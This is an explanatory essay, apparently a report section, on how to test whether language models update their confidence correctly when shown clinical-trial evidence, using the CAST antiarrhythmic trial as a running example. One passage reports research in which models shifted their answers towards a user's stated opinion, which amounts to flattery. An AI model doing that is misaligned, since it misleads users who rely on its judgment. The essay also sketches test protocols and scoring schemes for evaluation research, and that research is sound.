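Suppose a model gives a treatment a 60% chance of working. It also estimates that a trial would have a 20% chance of finding no benefit if the treatment works and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If the trial does find no benefit, the model's confidence should fall to (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 27%. If it gives 50% instead, it has updated too little according to its own estimates. This test doesn't require knowing whether the treatment works, so it is suitable for questions that experts still dispute.

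Atwell and colleagues then repeat the question with an opinion added, attributed either to the user or to somebody else. The opinion is the same in both cases, so a model that moves further when it is the user's is probably flattering the user. They tested this on predicting how conversations would end and on judging whether behaviour was moral or culturally acceptable. Models shifted towards the user's view. This usually made their updates less accurate, but it sometimes accidentally brought models that tended to update too little closer to the right answer.

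But consistency with Bayes' rule isn't enough. The confident observer in the earlier CAST calculation followed the rule exactly and still thought the drugs probably helped.

Igoe and colleagues compared models' updates with what turned out to be true. If a model doubles its odds for a group of hypotheses, the odds that a hypothesis in that group is true should be about twice as high. They summarise this as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Qwen3-30B, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Training it to give accurate probabilities raised the slope to 0.89. A model can be accurate overall and still overreact to each new result. Another version they trained gave the most accurate probabilities of any model tested, but its slope was only 0.41.

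Much of the overreaction may come from models giving their own earlier beliefs too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this weight for nine models on arithmetic questions and found values between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. With a weight of 0.5, a model that started with odds of 9 to 1 would act as if they had been 3 to 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the rule, but it covered only models without the extra training that turns them into assistants.

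In medicine, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied the evidence and the earlier belief separately. Qwen3-8B estimated the chance that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers first kept its previous estimate the same and changed the patient's breathing measurements:

| Strength of the change | Patient worse | Patient better |
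|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

Stronger evidence moved the estimate further, as it should. Bad news moved it more than good news. The estimate had more room to rise than to fall, but that doesn't fully explain the difference for moderate and strong changes.

The researchers then kept the measurements the same and changed the previous estimate they showed the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some effect is reasonable, since an earlier estimate may contain information about the patient. But when the researchers showed the model its own earlier estimates for real patients, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at this task to begin with, so a stronger model might behave differently. The average error also grew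 in the seven other models tested, though in some by less than a point.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

A model should reach the same conclusion from a fixed set of independent results regardless of their order. This is one of the easiest checks to run, because researchers only need to shuffle the results and ask the model again.

Igoe and colleagues did this and found that the version of their model with the most accurate probabilities gave extra weight to whatever it saw first, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26. Models that reasoned in writing before they answered showed less of this bias. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared how a language model and a standard statistical method estimated an unknown pattern from a few observations. The language model's final estimate could change with the order of the observations, while the statistical method's always stayed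 the same.

Igoe and colleagues also showed models a supporting result and an opposing one, first separately and then together. Seeing both should change a model's log-odds by the sum of the changes from seeing each alone. Before training, Qwen3-30B's odds after seeing both were off by a factor of more than five.

For medical guidance, the test should shuffle the documents but keep their dates. The model should follow a 2025 guideline over the 2015 one it replaces, whichever comes first in the prompt. If the answer depends on the order, the model isn't using the dates properly.

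A test should also include evidence both for and against the model's earlier conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, found that models handled new information better when it agreed with an earlier conclusion than when it went against it. This difference remained or grew in all six models that the researchers retested with the questions in reverse order.

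### Strong and weak evidence for one claim

To test whether a model can tell strong evidence from weak, one can show it strong evidence for a claim in one conversation and weak evidence for the same claim in another, then compare its responses. Qi and Lerman's experiment, which varied sources and studies, came close to this but combined the two in a single score.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, clearly separated strong evidence from weak evidence. One claim they used to test the model was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. The later analysis may add useful detail, but only ARISE adds independent support.

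When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly which paper was independent, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened with claims about asthma and kidney disease. In two further cases, instructing it to group the papers by trial cut the error rate from four in five attempts to none. Results for four smaller models were mixed, and five medical claims are too few to say how common the error is. The error could matter a great deal for heavily marketed drugs, since a company can publish one trial many times.

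The experiment also shows why a quiz about study design isn't enough. GPT-5.5 knew the relevant fact and didn't use it.

### Forecasts made before the results

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence before a trial's results are published, when it can't copy the answer from a guideline or anyone else. Once the results are out, they can calculate a Brier score, as in the calibration tests described earlier. This is the only design here that could reward a model for doubting an accepted practice before the experts did.

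The method is well established outside medicine. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 334 forecasting-site questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has models forecast the same 230 events at successive dates, so one can see whether their forecasts improve as news comes in.

A low Brier score can be misleading, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out in its analysis of 3,000 questions from a prediction market. If most outcomes are the same, a forecaster can do well by always giving the average rate. In the largest count of medical reversals, 24% of the trials that tested an established practice contradicted it. Someone who gave every practice a 24% chance of reversal would score 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18, without knowing anything about the individual treatments. A model has to score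 lower than that, not just lower than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%.

*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) compared its model's forecasts for drug trials with the average success rate. The model's forecasts were better for 79% of phase 1 trials, the earliest kind, but for only 48% of phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage studies more like the ones that overturn accepted treatments.

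Harms may be easier to predict. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, used the public registrations of 22,107 trials to predict which group of patients would have more serious adverse events. This is close to the question one would have wanted to ask about CAST in 1987. Their best model scored 77.6 on a scale where guessing gets 50. But a drug often has more side effects than a placebo, so part of that score may come from recognising which group got the drug.

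### A protocol based on CAST

The following protocol combines several of these ideas. It uses an invented drug, and each step takes place in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answers can't influence its later ones.

1. **Prior question.** Tell the model that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats after a heart attack, that many doctors prescribe it, and that no trial has measured its effect on survival. Ask how likely it is that the drug reduces deaths.
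2. **Strong evidence.** Give the same background and add a result like CAST's: in a randomised trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drug died, against 22 of 725 on a placebo. Ask again.
3. **Weak evidence (the foil).** Give the background with a much smaller randomised trial, in which 5 of 60 patients on the drug died, against 2 of 60 on a placebo. Ask again.

The relative risk is 2.5 in both trials, but the small one has only seven deaths. A model that uses only the relative risk will update equally on both.

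The right amount of movement depends on where the model starts. Applying the earlier Bayesian calculation to both trials gives these figures for the two observers' confidence that the drug reduces deaths:

| | Before any trial | After the small trial | After the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident observer | 99% | 98% | 64% |
| Cautious observer | 76% | About 51% | 0.3% |

Both observers move much further after the large trial, and a good model should show the same pattern.

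The Brier score then measures accuracy as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. In CAST, the claim that the drugs reduced deaths was false, so the outcome counts as 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one of 0.6 scores 0.6² = 0.36. The model that forecast 0.6 does better here, but it would have done worse if the drugs had worked, scoring 0.16 instead of 0.01. Over many claims, always forecasting 0.9 beats always forecasting 0.6 only if more than 75% of the claims are true. A single reversal therefore can't show which model is better calibrated.

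Even a correct Brier score can reward the wrong behaviour. Here are three imaginary models, with the cost of each forecast in brackets:

| | Before any trial | After the small trial | After the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 0.90 (0.81) | 0.90 (0.81) | 0.90 (0.81) |
| Reasonable model | 0.60 (0.36) | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.05 (0.003) |
| Jumpy model | 0.60 (0.36) | 0.05 (0.003) | 0.05 (0.003) |

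The jumpy model gets the best score, although it treated seven deaths as proof. The weak evidence happened to point the right way. To catch this, the test must also include invented drugs that save lives but did badly in a small trial by chance. For such a drug, the jumpy model's forecast of 0.05 would get a penalty of 0.90, and the reasonable model's forecast of 0.40 would get a penalty of 0.36.

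Researchers could add more control cases that should hardly change the model's confidence, such as a second paper about the large trial or a user who insists, without giving a reason, that the drug works.

### When the model already knows the answer

A current model that reads about encainide will know that CAST found it deadly. Its answer to the first question would already reflect that result, so the trial data would give it no reason to change its answer.

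Invented drugs partly avoid this problem. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took real trial reports and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. They then asked nine models what the trials showed. The models mostly accepted the evidence at face value, whatever the treatment was. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the substitutions raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

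Accepting the evidence is sensible for a made-up word, because the model has no other information, but not for mustard gas, because anyone who knows what mustard gas is should start with a very low prior. A test that used only invented drugs would miss this failure to combine new evidence with old knowledge. It also couldn't show whether a model in 1987 would have flagged flecainide's possible effects on damaged heart muscle, because an invented drug has no pharmacology unless the researchers supply some.

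The disguise can also fail, as it often did when Koyun hid the treatments in real trial plans. A model might recognise CAST from its 56 deaths among 730 patients, so researchers should change the numbers while keeping the strength of the evidence about the same.

Testing a model on trials that haven't reported yet avoids the memory problem completely and lets the model use everything it knows about a real drug. But trials often take years, and if about a quarter of them contradict established practice, 100 trials will produce only about 25 reversals.

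A third option is to test a model whose training text ends before the result. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably. The paper uses Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and whose training text stops at 1913.

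Developers must take care to keep later knowledge out of a model with a historical cutoff. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools when they converted scanned pages to text, because such tools can insert present-day facts. When Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they used only words found in historical documents. They also used 2,344 historical events to check, among other things, that the model lacked knowledge from after its cutoff.

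These models are also less capable than commercial ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers. If such a model misjudged a treatment, it would be hard to tell whether the evidence at the time was misleading or the model was weak.

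The training text of Talkie and TypewriterLM ends too early to test them on CAST, but the same method could work with a later cutoff. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* has turned 395 medical reversals into short test claims. The trials behind them appeared between 2003 and 2017, so a model trained only on text from 2002 or earlier would have seen almost none of the results. Researchers could ask for its confidence in each practice, show it the trial, and ask again. They would also need to include practices that later trials confirmed, because otherwise a model that doubted everything would score best.
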